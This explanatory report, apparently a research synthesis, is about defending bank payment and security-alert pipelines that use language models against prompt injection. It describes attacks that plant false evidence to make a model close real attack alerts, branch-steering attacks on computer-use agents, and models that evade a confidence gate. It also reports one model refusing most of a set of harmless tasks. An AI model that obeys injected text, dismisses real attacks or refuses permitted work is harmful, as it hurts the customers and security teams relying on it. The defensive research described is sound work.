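Giving reviewers more explanation is unlikely to solve this problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time with a simpler interface and 77.4% with a richer one. They overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time with the simpler interface and 35.4% with the richer one, though that difference could be due to chance. The richer interface made people more willing to follow the AI, but no better at judging when to follow it. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a language model's analysis to predictions about income and reoffending did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong predictions.

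*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. The bank could use the first kind by showing reviewers the raw evidence and recording their decision before they can open the note.

The evidence is mixed on whether people reject more wrong suggestions when they make a decision before seeing the explanation. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that earlier studies found this benefit, but its own experiment did not. Danry and colleagues' participants also rated every headline before seeing the AI's verdict, and the deceptive verdicts still changed their minds. Recording the reviewer's first decision would at least show the bank how often the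 note changes it, and in which direction.

Requiring the model to cite its evidence could make a misleading explanation more convincing if nobody checks the citations, because citations were among the most persuasive features in Fan and colleagues' experiment. They propose, but did not test, software that checks each number and citation and labels it as verified or unverifiable. If the analyst model cites fields, as Pandey and Bhujang recommend, the bank's software could show each field's actual contents next to the note. Pointing to the evidence may not be enough, since highlighting text in *AI Knows Best?* had no notable effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

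The bank could also mark any text an attacker could write, for example by showing everything the payer wrote in a separate colour. There seem to be no published tests of whether this helps reviewers. It should be most useful when a note states the payer's claim as fact, such as "The branch approved this deposit". The reviewer would see that the only support for this sentence is the reference the payer wrote. Software that tracks the source of each field has to do the marking, because a misled model could mark the text wrongly.

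Another option is to add cases with known false notes to the queue and count how many each reviewer catches. This would measure the invented 60% directly, though it too seems untested for misleading explanations. It would take many cases, because a reviewer who catches all 30 seeded notes could still miss 7% of such notes, at 90% confidence, by the same formula that gave the bound for injection detectors. The seeded notes also have to resemble real attacks, and too many of them might teach reviewers to distrust correct notes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, about two-thirds of all overrides were already rejections of correct advice.

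All of these remedies take time, so reviewers' workload affects security. Security analysts already face more alerts than they can examine carefully, and many are false alarms. The strictest injection detector described earlier would flag about 22,000 harmless payments in every 100,000. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take over 1,800 hours, and a hurried reviewer is likely to read the note and skip the evidence. The bank may be safer with a less sensitive detector and fewer, more careful reviews, but it would have to test this with seeded cases.

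### When the score is the decision

A reviewer who nearly always follows the score adds little protection, and EU law may treat the score itself as the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

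In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and passes the score to lenders. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on the ruling, explains that the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender makes the final decision.

The Court relied on what happens in practice. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) cites the German court that referred the case as saying that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court was also concerned that people would otherwise lose their right to information about the logic behind the decision. Having a loan officer involved is therefore not enough to keep a lender's score outside Article 22, and records of how often staff override the score could become evidence. The ruling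 concerns a score passed from one company to another, so it is less clear how it applies when a bank scores its own customers.

Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much information people can demand. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed that question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data were used and how. The company that made the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", and handing over the algorithm is not enough.

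A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

A plausible but false explanation would not meet this standard, though the customer could not easily detect it. The Court suggests that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Slack and colleagues showed that a model's owner can manipulate these explanations. Even an accurate one tells a dishonest applicant which figures to falsify.

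## How can analysis be separated from enforcement?

A bank cannot rely on reviewers to correct a misled model, because they often miss false explanations. The bank can instead limit what the model's output can change. Security engineers have long controlled access to files and networks in a similar way, with one component deciding whether to allow access and another enforcing the decision.

### Decision points and enforcement points

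XACML, a language for writing access rules from the standards body OASIS, separates making a decision from enforcing it. A policy decision point applies the rules to an access request and returns a decision. A policy enforcement point requests that decision and carries it out. A policy information point supplies facts that the rules need, such as a user's role. In the 2024 draft of version 4.0, the decision can be "permit", "deny", "not applicable" or "indeterminate".

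The US standards agency NIST applies the same split to company networks in *Zero Trust Architecture* by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020). "Zero trust" means that nobody gets access merely for being inside the network. KuppingerCole's *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture* notes that the guide refers to XACML's decision and enforcement points. According to CyberDefenders' *Zero Trust Architecture*, one component decides whether to allow a request and another opens or closes the connection. The two communicate over a channel that carries no application traffic, which makes it harder for someone who controls that traffic to forge a decision.

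In the hypothetical bank, the policy layer is the decision point and the payment software is the enforcement point. The fraud model and the analyst model are closest to information points, because they supply inputs but don't make decisions. Unlike ordinary information points, they produce outputs that an outsider can influence.

### Why a threshold is not enough

The bank's original design already separated analysis from enforcement. The fraud model could not release a payment, because separate software compared its score with thresholds of 0.40 and 0.80. But if a thief lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.30, that software releases the payment, as its rules require, so separating the code did not reduce the model's influence on the outcome.

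Network access control can have the same weakness. According to SecurityWeek, the decision component in NIST's design uses a "trust algorithm" that can be based on criteria or a score. A criteria-based algorithm requires certain conditions to hold, while a score-based one adds up weighted evidence, so an attacker who can improve some inputs may offset unfavorable ones. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to their architecture.

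A more useful test is to ask which outcomes a wrong score can still change. Let f be the facts about a payment that the bank can establish for itself, m everything the models output, and D(f, m) the resulting decision. The outcomes open to someone who controls the models are then

R(f) = {D(f, m) : m is any output the models could give}

If R(f) contains a single outcome, the thief gains nothing on that payment by misleading the models. In the original design, R(f) contains release, review and block for every payment. Even so, the separation prevents a misled model from taking other actions, such as changing the payee's account number.

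### One-way authority

The bank can shrink R(f) by letting a model make the treatment of a payment stricter but never more lenient. Rank the outcomes as release, review and block, from lenient to strict. The policy layer works out a minimum treatment, b(f), from the facts alone, and the system applies whichever is stricter:

D(f, m) = max(b(f), m)

XACML has an older form of this rule, called "deny-overrides", in which a single "deny" outweighs any number of "permit" results.

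Because D is never more lenient than b(f), a misled model cannot release a payment that the rules would have stopped. It can still fail to stop a payment that the rules would release, so one-way authority gives little protection to a bank with weak rules.

The bank also gives up one of the most valuable uses of a model, which is to clear harmless cases cheaply. The model can still in effect clear a case if the policy layer sends a payment to review and the reviewer releases it because of the model's reassuring case note. The restriction therefore has to cover what the reviewer sees as well as what the software does.

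### Facts the attacker cannot falsify

The minimum treatment is only as reliable as the facts it is based on. A thief can lie in a payment's reference text but not about the amount, because the bank knows how much money it is about to send. A rule based on the amount is therefore safe to use even though the thief chooses the amount, and it also limits the loss directly.

Other facts are true but easy for a thief to create, as with the €1 payment to a new payee. If "known payee" means one the account first paid at least 30 days ago, the thief has to wait a month, during which the customer may notice.

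### Fixed output fields

If the bank wants information from the reference text, it can have a model fill in a form instead of writing a note. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies this to CV screening. A separate model reads each CV and fills in fields such as years of experience, and the system ranks candidates by those fields. A malicious CV cannot pass on an instruction to ignore rival candidates, because no field can hold such an instruction, but it can still inflate its own candidate's score.

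*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measures the remaining influence by how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among k options at most log₂ k bits, which is too little to carry a new instruction to another model. But the number of bits is a poor guide to the damage. "Is this payment safe?" needs only a one-bit answer, and that answer is what the thief wants to control. The bank should ask the model for descriptions, such as what kind of payment the payer says this is, and let code decide whether the payment is safe.

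### A second signal

A second opinion helps if the attacker cannot mislead both sources at once. The XACML specification gives the example of a high-value financial transaction that needs approval from more than one person, each acting in a different capacity. Two language models that read the same reference text are a much weaker check, since a plausible lie is likely to mislead both. Calling the customer on a phone number the bank has held for months is better, because a thief with a new phone cannot answer.

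### Failing closed

In XACML's terms, a refused or malformed analysis is "indeterminate", and a bank that fails closed holds the payment. The check has to include truncated answers, because carelessly written code may accept a form with its last field missing and fill the gap with a default such as "no concerns".

Failing closed can create a lot of extra work even without an attacker. In a 2026 benchmark described below, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that it recognised the setting as a security test, so an ordinary bank would probably see far fewer refusals. But even a 1% refusal rate on 100,000 payments would give a bank 1,000 more cases to review.

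### Caps, delays and reversibility

Some controls limit the loss even if every model is wrong. If the bank allows at most €250 a day to new payees from each account, and the customer notices after four days, the thief gets at most €1,000 from that account. The cap has to apply to the day's total, because a thief can split a payment into smaller ones.

The harder a step is to undo, the more evidence it should require. A bank can release a blocked payment in seconds, but it may never recover one it has released. Delaying a payment gives the customer time to cancel and does little harm when the payment is not urgent. A security team can easily restore a quarantined file. It can also reopen a closed alert, but only if someone has a reason to look at it again.

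### Explanations written by code

The policy layer can explain its own decision because it records the rule it applied and the values it used. "Held because the phone and the payee are new and today's total exceeds €250" is an accurate account of the decision regardless of what the models wrote. Such explanations are less useful when the rule relies on a score. "Blocked because the fraud score was 0.86" is true but gives a customer little to contest, and a fuller answer needs a feature attribution, which has the weaknesses already described.

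The same applies to approval screens. If a screen asks a manager to approve "the agreed deposit", it is using the agent's wording. Code can instead show the amount and account number from the payment order that the software will execute. The bank should also ask for few approvals, because an accurate screen doesn't help if the manager has stopped reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

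### Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

These controls suit a pipeline where code makes the decision. Agents are harder to control because a language model chooses the actions. An investigation agent at the bank might search records, write to a customer and close the case. If it reads the payer's text between these steps, that text can influence its next action.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed splitting an AI assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses actions but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary code, called the controller, passes material between them.

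When a user wants a summary of an email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as a variable, VAR1. It then tells the controller to get a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model, store it as VAR2, and show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model receives only the variable names, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it. The controller may pass an answer from the quarantined model to the privileged model only after checking that the answer is on a fixed list of categories.

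Willison called this solution "pretty bad", partly because it makes software more complicated. One mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

### CaMeL

The design also had a flaw, which Willison describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and text hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

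CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with this by tracking data. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, the interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which might allow emails to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

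*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, the simulated tasks mentioned earlier, while keeping task performance comparable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models and in a harder setting, where a coordinating agent hands work to specialised agents. They tried 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table shows the share that succeeded.

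| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, so this benchmark cannot show how much CaMeL would add for such a model against an adaptive attacker. The better argument for CaMeL is that outside text, however persuasive, cannot add an action to a plan the privileged model has already written.

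In every attack that still succeeded with CaMeL in each agent, one agent correctly handled outside text as untrusted but then pasted it into its instructions to a second agent, which treated those instructions as coming from its user. At the bank, this could happen if an investigation agent put its case note into a request to the agent that writes to customers. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

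The restrictions make agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the model had to write its plan before seeing any data and could not add a step later.

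The tracking also has gaps. Suppose a program sets "verified" to "yes" and changes it to "no" if the payer's text looks suspicious. If the text looks harmless, the value stays at "yes", and the interpreter can still treat it as trusted even though the payer's text determined it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their system inherits this fault from CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of Python prevent strong guarantees about where information flows, and recommends a stricter language.

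### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues, chooses one action at a time instead of writing a full plan. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides the data in a variable so the planning model can continue without reading it. A policy check then blocks important actions if untrusted data influenced the choice.

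Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They compared it with a basic agent that reads everything and with a simpler design that hides all tool results.

| Design | Successful injections, no checks | Successful injections, with checks | Banking tasks done, no checks | Banking tasks done, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 0 | 98.8% | 37.5% |
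| All results hidden | 0 | 0 | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 65.0% | 52.5% |

The policy check stops the attacks in all three designs, and hiding the data reduces how many legitimate tasks it also blocks. Banking loses more tasks than most areas because many of them require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. Across all four task areas, FIDES with checks completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks. The lead grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger model, so current models should lose fewer tasks to the checks.

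In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the account's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the payment descriptions, which payers write, so the model saw only fields such as amounts and dates. The model flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password, and no text in a description could have affected that decision.

### What isolation leaves exposed

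Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle behind these designs: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns that follow it. An agent can pick from a fixed list of actions without seeing the results, or commit to a plan before it reads anything. A system can give each document to a separate model, as in the CV example, or use Willison's two models. It can also have a model write a program, as CaMeL does, or delete the user's request from the model's input once the request is no longer needed.

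These defenses protect the choice of actions much better than their content. FIDES can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in its body. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could still tell the quarantined model to write an empty summary. A stricter policy could also require trusted content, but that would rule out sending any summary of outside text.

The zeros in the FIDES table exclude three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successful against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues removed all three after inspecting them, and one of their reasons for removing cases was that an attack changed only text and not the agent's actions. That is reasonable for an agent that sends emails, but an attack on an analyst model may only need to change text, because a thief who wants a false case note doesn't have to trigger a tool.

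*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), like earlier work of this kind, assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. These designs would therefore not protect against a backdoor in the planning model.

### Steering an approved plan

A plan that fixes every action in advance is too rigid for most investigations. The bank's agent needs a rule such as "if the claim is confirmed, close the case; otherwise, escalate it". Both actions are then part of the approved plan, and the payer's text may determine which one the agent takes.

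Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner has to allow for many situations it cannot see. The agents' plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. In one attack, an advert imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it while following its plan for dismissing cookie notices.

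A model's report of what is on the screen can be checked against the web page's code or against a second, independent vision model. Researchers designed an attack to show the limits of both checks. Their fake notice also appears in the page's code, so the first check finds no inconsistency. To get past the second, they altered an advert's pixels so that the first model gave a plausible account that matched what the verifier expected. A cross-check therefore adds little protection when the attacker can shape the evidence it relies on.

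Foerster and colleagues expected any defence for computer-use agents to be probabilistic, because the effect of a click depends on what is under it. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, avoided this problem by checking the network request that a click sends. In their system, COBRA, a trusted model writes the plan and sets limits for each branch, such as which websites it may contact and which values a form may contain. Ordinary code then compares every outgoing request with those limits.

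COBRA was tested on 101 tasks, including bank transfers, in 199 attack configurations, and it stopped every attack. On the 74 configurations that other agents could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a plain dual-model agent. COBRA kept 97% of the dual-model agent's performance on harmless tasks. But the dual-model agent is already a weak baseline, since Foerster and colleagues' design kept at most 57% of leading models' performance on a different benchmark.

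An attack counted as successful only if a harmful request broke the limits in force at that moment. The result shows that the code enforces its limits, but it is weaker evidence that a planner will choose good ones. If the plan lets the bank's agent close a case whenever the quarantined model reports "claim plausible", closing the case breaks no limit, even if an attack caused that report.

COBRA's most useful idea for a risk pipeline is to accept a sensitive value only if it comes from the user or from a source that the plan authorises, and to reject it if it appears only in untrusted content. If no permitted source has the value, COBRA asks the user. A lender could apply the same rule to an applicant's income, accepting the figure only if it also appears in records from the employer or the tax office.

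### The payment pipeline redesigned

The invented bank can combine these controls. Its policy layer first sets a minimum treatment from the bank's own records.

| What the bank's records show | Minimum treatment |
|---|---|
| Phone and payee both known for at least 30 days | Release up to €5,000, review above that |
| Phone or payee newer, such payments total at most €250 today | Release |
| Phone or payee newer, such payments total more than €250 today | Review |
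| Customer has reported the account stolen | Block |

The fraud model keeps its thresholds but can only make the treatment stricter. The analyst model is now quarantined. It reads the reference text and fills in a form. One field gives the kind of payment the payer describes (deposit, bill, gift, refund, other or none). Two yes-or-no fields record whether the text claims the bank has approved the payment and whether it contains an instruction to software or staff. The form has 24 possible answers (about 4.6 bits), none of which is "safe".

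Now suppose the thief sends €1,900 at noon from a new phone to a new payee, with the reference "Deposit for flat, agreed with branch". The payment goes through these steps:

1. The policy layer finds that the phone and the payee are new and that the total exceeds €250, so the minimum treatment is review.
2. The fraud model returns 0.46, which also means review. A score of 0.05 would have made no difference.
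3. The quarantined model reports a deposit, a claim of approval and no order.
4. Because of the claim, code searches the branch's register of agreements, using the account numbers and none of the thief's words. It finds no agreement.
5. Code writes the reviewer's summary, which gives the rule that held the payment and adds that the payer claims a branch agreement and that the register contains none. The thief's own words appear in a separate box, marked as the payer's.
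6. The reviewer cannot release the payment until the customer has confirmed it on a phone number that the bank has held for at least 30 days. A released payment then waits 24 hours, and the customer can cancel it.

Only branch staff can write in the register, so it is safer than old case notes, where the thief may have planted the same story.

The next table compares the two designs. The last row assumes that the thief has completely misled both models.

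| What the thief sends | Original pipeline | Redesigned pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| €1,900 with a plausible lie | Review, with a note that may repeat the lie | Review, with the claim marked as unsupported |
| €1,900 with an order to call it routine | Review, with a note that may call it routine | Review, since no answer on the form means "routine" |
| €1,900 with text that makes the model refuse | Released, if payments without a note go through | Review, without a form |
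| €250 with both models misled | Released | Released, up to €250 a day |

The thief can still affect the form. An injected instruction might make the quarantined model report a gift with no claim of approval, so the code would skip the register search. The reviewer would lose a warning, but the payment would stay in review and the bank would still call the customer.

The call is the weakest part of this design. Many thieves persuade customers to make the payment themselves, for example by posing as the police. The customer then uses a familiar phone, answers the call and confirms the payment in good faith. The independent signal is then as misleading as the others, and only the cap and the delay remain as safeguards.

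The protection also inconveniences honest customers. A tenant who owes a €1,900 deposit has to take a call and wait a day, even if the fraud model rates the payment as almost certainly harmless. The bank could raise the cap from €250 to €500 when the risk score is very low. That would restore some of the model's authority, but even if the model were fully misled, the additional loss would be at most €250 per account per day.

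### Flooding the reviewers

One-way authority makes it hard to get a harmful payment released, but it also makes it easy to stop harmless payments, so an attacker can cause false alarms on purpose.

Suppose the bank's 20 reviewers each handle 12 cases an hour for eight hours, or 1,920 cases a day together, and a normal day brings 1,500. An attacker sends 1,920 two-cent payments a day, each with a reference that makes the analyst model report an order to staff, which sends the payment to review. This costs €38.40 a day, much of which the attacker gets back if the payees are accomplices. The reviewers now receive 3,420 cases a day and fall 1,500 further behind each day. Legitimate payments are delayed, and a reviewer in a hurry is more likely to approve the one large fraud in the queue.

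To make the flood less effective, the bank can sort the queue by the amount at risk, which comes from its own records. The two-cent payments then go to the back. The bank can also group all alarms from one sender into a single case. An attacker would then need many accounts, but can buy them.

Another option is to reserve most of the reviewers' time for cases that the rules send to review, and to limit how many cases the models can add. Any payments the models flag beyond that limit get the minimum treatment that the rules set. An attacker could flood the queue to exceed the limit, but would gain only what the rules already allow, such as €250 a day to a new payee. This fallback is safe only if the rules would be acceptable without any model.

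For an attacker who wants to get a rival's account frozen, one false alarm may be enough. The bank can prevent this by letting the models raise a case to review but no further:

D(f, m) = max(b(f), min(m, review))

A misled model can then at most delay an honest customer's payment. But the fraud model can no longer block payments automatically, and every payment that scores above 0.80 adds to the reviewers' queue unless a rule blocks it first.

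Security teams are more exposed to flooding than banks. Their attackers do not need accounts or even two cents per attempt, because anyone can send suspicious requests to a public web server. Letting a model raise alerts but never close them also does little to relieve a security team of its existing false alarms, and that relief is often the reason for using a model.

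## How much damage does the separation prevent, and at what cost?

Separating analysis from enforcement is worthwhile if it prevents enough harm from a wrong or misled model to justify the reviewers' time it takes. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured both in a simulated company whose security team uses language models to sort alerts. Canale also wrote the design essay that the study tests, but the study covers the design's failures as fully as its successes.

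### The simulated company

The simulated company is modelled on what Google has published about its systems. It has 200 staff, 343 managed devices and 23 internal services, and produces about 415,000 log events a day. The simulator adds 26 types of attack, such as an employee misusing emergency access, and harmless activity that resembles them, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real outage, so Canale has a record of which events belong to which attack.

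Detectors turn suspicious events into signals. Other software combines signals about the same person, device or service into alerts, each with a risk score. A language model then reads each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the person's role. If the model answers "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closes.

One attack can raise several alerts, for example on a laptop, an account and a server. If the model closes two of them, an analyst still sees the third. Canale therefore counts an attack as erased only if the detectors found it and the model closed all of its alerts.

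The study compares detectors by the share of attacks they find before false positives exceed ten a day, since analysts can read only a limited number of alerts. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day, and they found no attacks within the ten-a-day limit. The best method, which passes risk between linked people, devices and services, found 71% of attacks within that limit.

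### Models that could close any alert

In the first experiments, the model read every alert from a simpler method that does not use those links. The detectors had found 39 of 73 attacks.

| Who decides | False positives a day | Detected attacks erased |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite (small) | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with a policy gate | 7.3 | 11 of 39 (28%) |
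| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |

The policy gate is a fixed rule that lets the model close an alert only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score is below 0.9. Without the gate, both models removed about 90% of the false positives but also a large share of the real attacks. Over the day and a half that Canale scored, the gate kept six real attacks from being closed and left about seven more false positives open.

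These losses were mostly ordinary misjudgements. Some of the logs contained fixed injected text, such as an instruction to classify the event as benign, but this text had little effect in a separate test. Canale generated the same events with and without the text and compared the verdicts. When every field the attacker could write contained the text, it caused flash-lite to close one attack and to keep three that the model would otherwise have closed. It did not cause Gemini 4 to close any.

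An adaptive attacker did much better. This attacker was a second language model that wrote text for fields an intruder controls, such as a program's name or the stated reason for using emergency access. After each attempt, it received only the verdict and tried again.

| Model | Closed without attacker text | Rest closed on first try | Rest closed by last try | By last try, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
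| Flash-lite, 8 tries | 19 of 46 | 22% | 56% | 30% |
| Gemini 4, 4 tries | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% | 8% |

The text that worked was false evidence, such as a program name stating that engineers had authorised a debugging session for an urgent fix. The attacker would have got 34 of 46 attacks past flash-lite, including 19 that it closed unaided. However, more than 80% of attempts made the model call the activity malicious, so a security team could watch for repeated attempts by looking for a run of such verdicts on one account.

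### The complete pipeline

Canale recommends a pipeline that uses the better detection method and restricts the model further. Rare, severe signals and all alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. The model decides the rest, subject to the policy gate.

Over three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, while whether the other 25 did depended on that output. Canale tried several models in that role, including one with 4 billion parameters that a company could run on its own machines.

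| Model | False positives a day | Erased, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Local model, one pass through its training examples | 2.2 | 15 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 4 |
| Local model, two passes | 10.2 | 0 |

Gemini 4 still wrongly closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert.

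Canale then ran the adaptive attacker on the seven suitable attacks among the 25, and the attacker erased none of them. It twice got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but each of those attacks had another alert whose text the attacker could not write. Gemini 4 closed the only alert for an eighth attack without the attacker's involvement, when Canale scored that alert again. The sample is small, so by the formula used earlier for injection detectors, no successes in seven attempts is compatible, at 90% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 28%.

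The separation also accounts for less of the improvement than the table suggests. When Canale removed all the restrictions but kept the better detection method, Gemini 4 erased only four of the 127 attacks, all of which survived when the restrictions were in place. Better detection contributed more, partly by finding more attacks and partly by producing several alerts for each one. Restrictions are a modest improvement for a careful model that nobody is trying to mislead, but they matter more when the model is poor or an attacker has misled it.

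### A calculation with 1,000 attacks

The number of detected attacks that a model erases is

attacks lost = N × d × e

where N is the number detected, d the share that the model is allowed to decide, and e the share of those that it erases. In Canale's pipeline d was 25 in 127, or about 20%. For 1,000 detected attacks:

| Attacks the model decides | Share it erases | Attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31% | 310 |
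| 200 | 31% | 62 |
| 200 | 60% | 120 |
| 200 | 100% | 200 |

The first two rows apply Gemini 4's error rate from the first experiments, and the second adds a policy that leaves the model 800 fewer attacks to handle. The second row may be optimistic, because the policy removes the most obvious attacks and the remaining ones are harder. The third row uses the error rate of the worst local model, which erased 15 of 25.

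The last row shows the loss when an attacker completely controls the model. The loss cannot exceed 200, however good the cover story is, so the bank or security team can work out the most it could lose this way without knowing how well its model resists persuasion.

That limit depends on the risk score. An intruder can move an attack from the protected 800 to the exposed 200 by keeping each alert's score below 0.9 and avoiding the severe signals. The evasion attacks on numerical scores described earlier are therefore also attacks on the policy layer.

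### Unfamiliar attacks, real logs and a useless gate

After fixing the design, Canale generated three more two-day periods. The pipeline did nearly as well, with 57% of all attacks reaching analysts, down from 61%, at the same 5.8 false positives a day. But this time Gemini 4 erased four attacks, about 3% of those the detectors had found.

Detection failed far more often than the model did. In the original three periods, the pipeline found 14 of 81 attacks (17%) of the ten types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules, compared with 113 of 128 (88%) of the familiar types. When an attack raises no alert, there is no attack report for the policy layer to protect.

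The pipelines did even worse on real logs. Canale ran several of them on 58 days of log-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include intrusions staged by a team of testers. Even when the pipelines were allowed 100 false positives a day, only one alert caught the testers, and it covered 19 of 169 cases. The records come from a single source and have no tables linking devices to their owners, so the pipelines had little to combine. The simulated company logs everything and has all the tables, and Canale accepts that the positive results from that simulation are best cases.

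The policy gate failed in a different way with the local models. Canale's training examples all gave a confidence of 0.9, so the trained models stated 0.9 every time, which the gate accepts. Because the models supplied the number being checked, the confidence rule gave no protection, and only the rules about risk scores still did. Canale suggests calculating confidence outside the model's text, for example from the probability the model gives its verdict, but did not test this.

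Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made the local model worse at handling unfamiliar attacks. After one pass through its training examples, a version that had never seen the ten newer attack types wrongly closed 36% of the alerts for those attacks. All six reinforcement learning runs raised this figure, to between 43% and 86%, while a second ordinary pass lowered it to 13%.

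The reward may explain this. Leaving aside points for citing evidence, a model earned 1 for closing a false positive and 0 for sending it to review. For a real attack it lost 1 by closing the alert and earned 0.5 by sending it to review. If p is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing is worth (1 − p) − p and review is worth 0.5p. Closing therefore pays whenever

1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

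This kind of training favors closing an alert that the model rates as 35% likely to be an attack. Canale raised the penalty for closing an attack fivefold, which should have lowered the cut-off to about 15%. The results were mixed, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

### The cost to reviewers

The restrictions that kept the complete pipeline from missing four attacks added 2.5 false positives a day, or about 11 over the four and a half days scored. That is roughly three wasted reviews for each additional attack caught, which is very little work. But the simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than is realistic for 200 staff. If attacks were a thousand times rarer and false positives stayed the same, each additional attack caught would require about 2,800 wasted reviews, or over 230 hours at five minutes each. A security team might well accept that much work to stop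 a serious intrusion, but a bank would not accept it to stop a €250 fraud.

Duplicate alerts make it harder for the model to dismiss an attack, but they also give analysts more work. Canale groups alerts on one person, device or service within 24 hours into a file for an analyst to open. The better detection method produced 4.3 files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 for the simpler one. Merging an attack's files into one incident would save time, but it would remove the protection if the model could close the whole incident with one verdict.

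Canale also compared human review with automatic response, using the verdicts from the first experiments. When a person reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. When the model could isolate a device or account by itself, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to 6 a day, but the team contained only 17 attacks, and 2 of the 16 automatic actions a day affected harmless activity. Separation therefore added about 70 reviews a day and about 20 minutes to the median time. The simulation models how long reviewers take, but apparently not how a misleading explanation affects their judgement, so it probably makes human review look better than it is.

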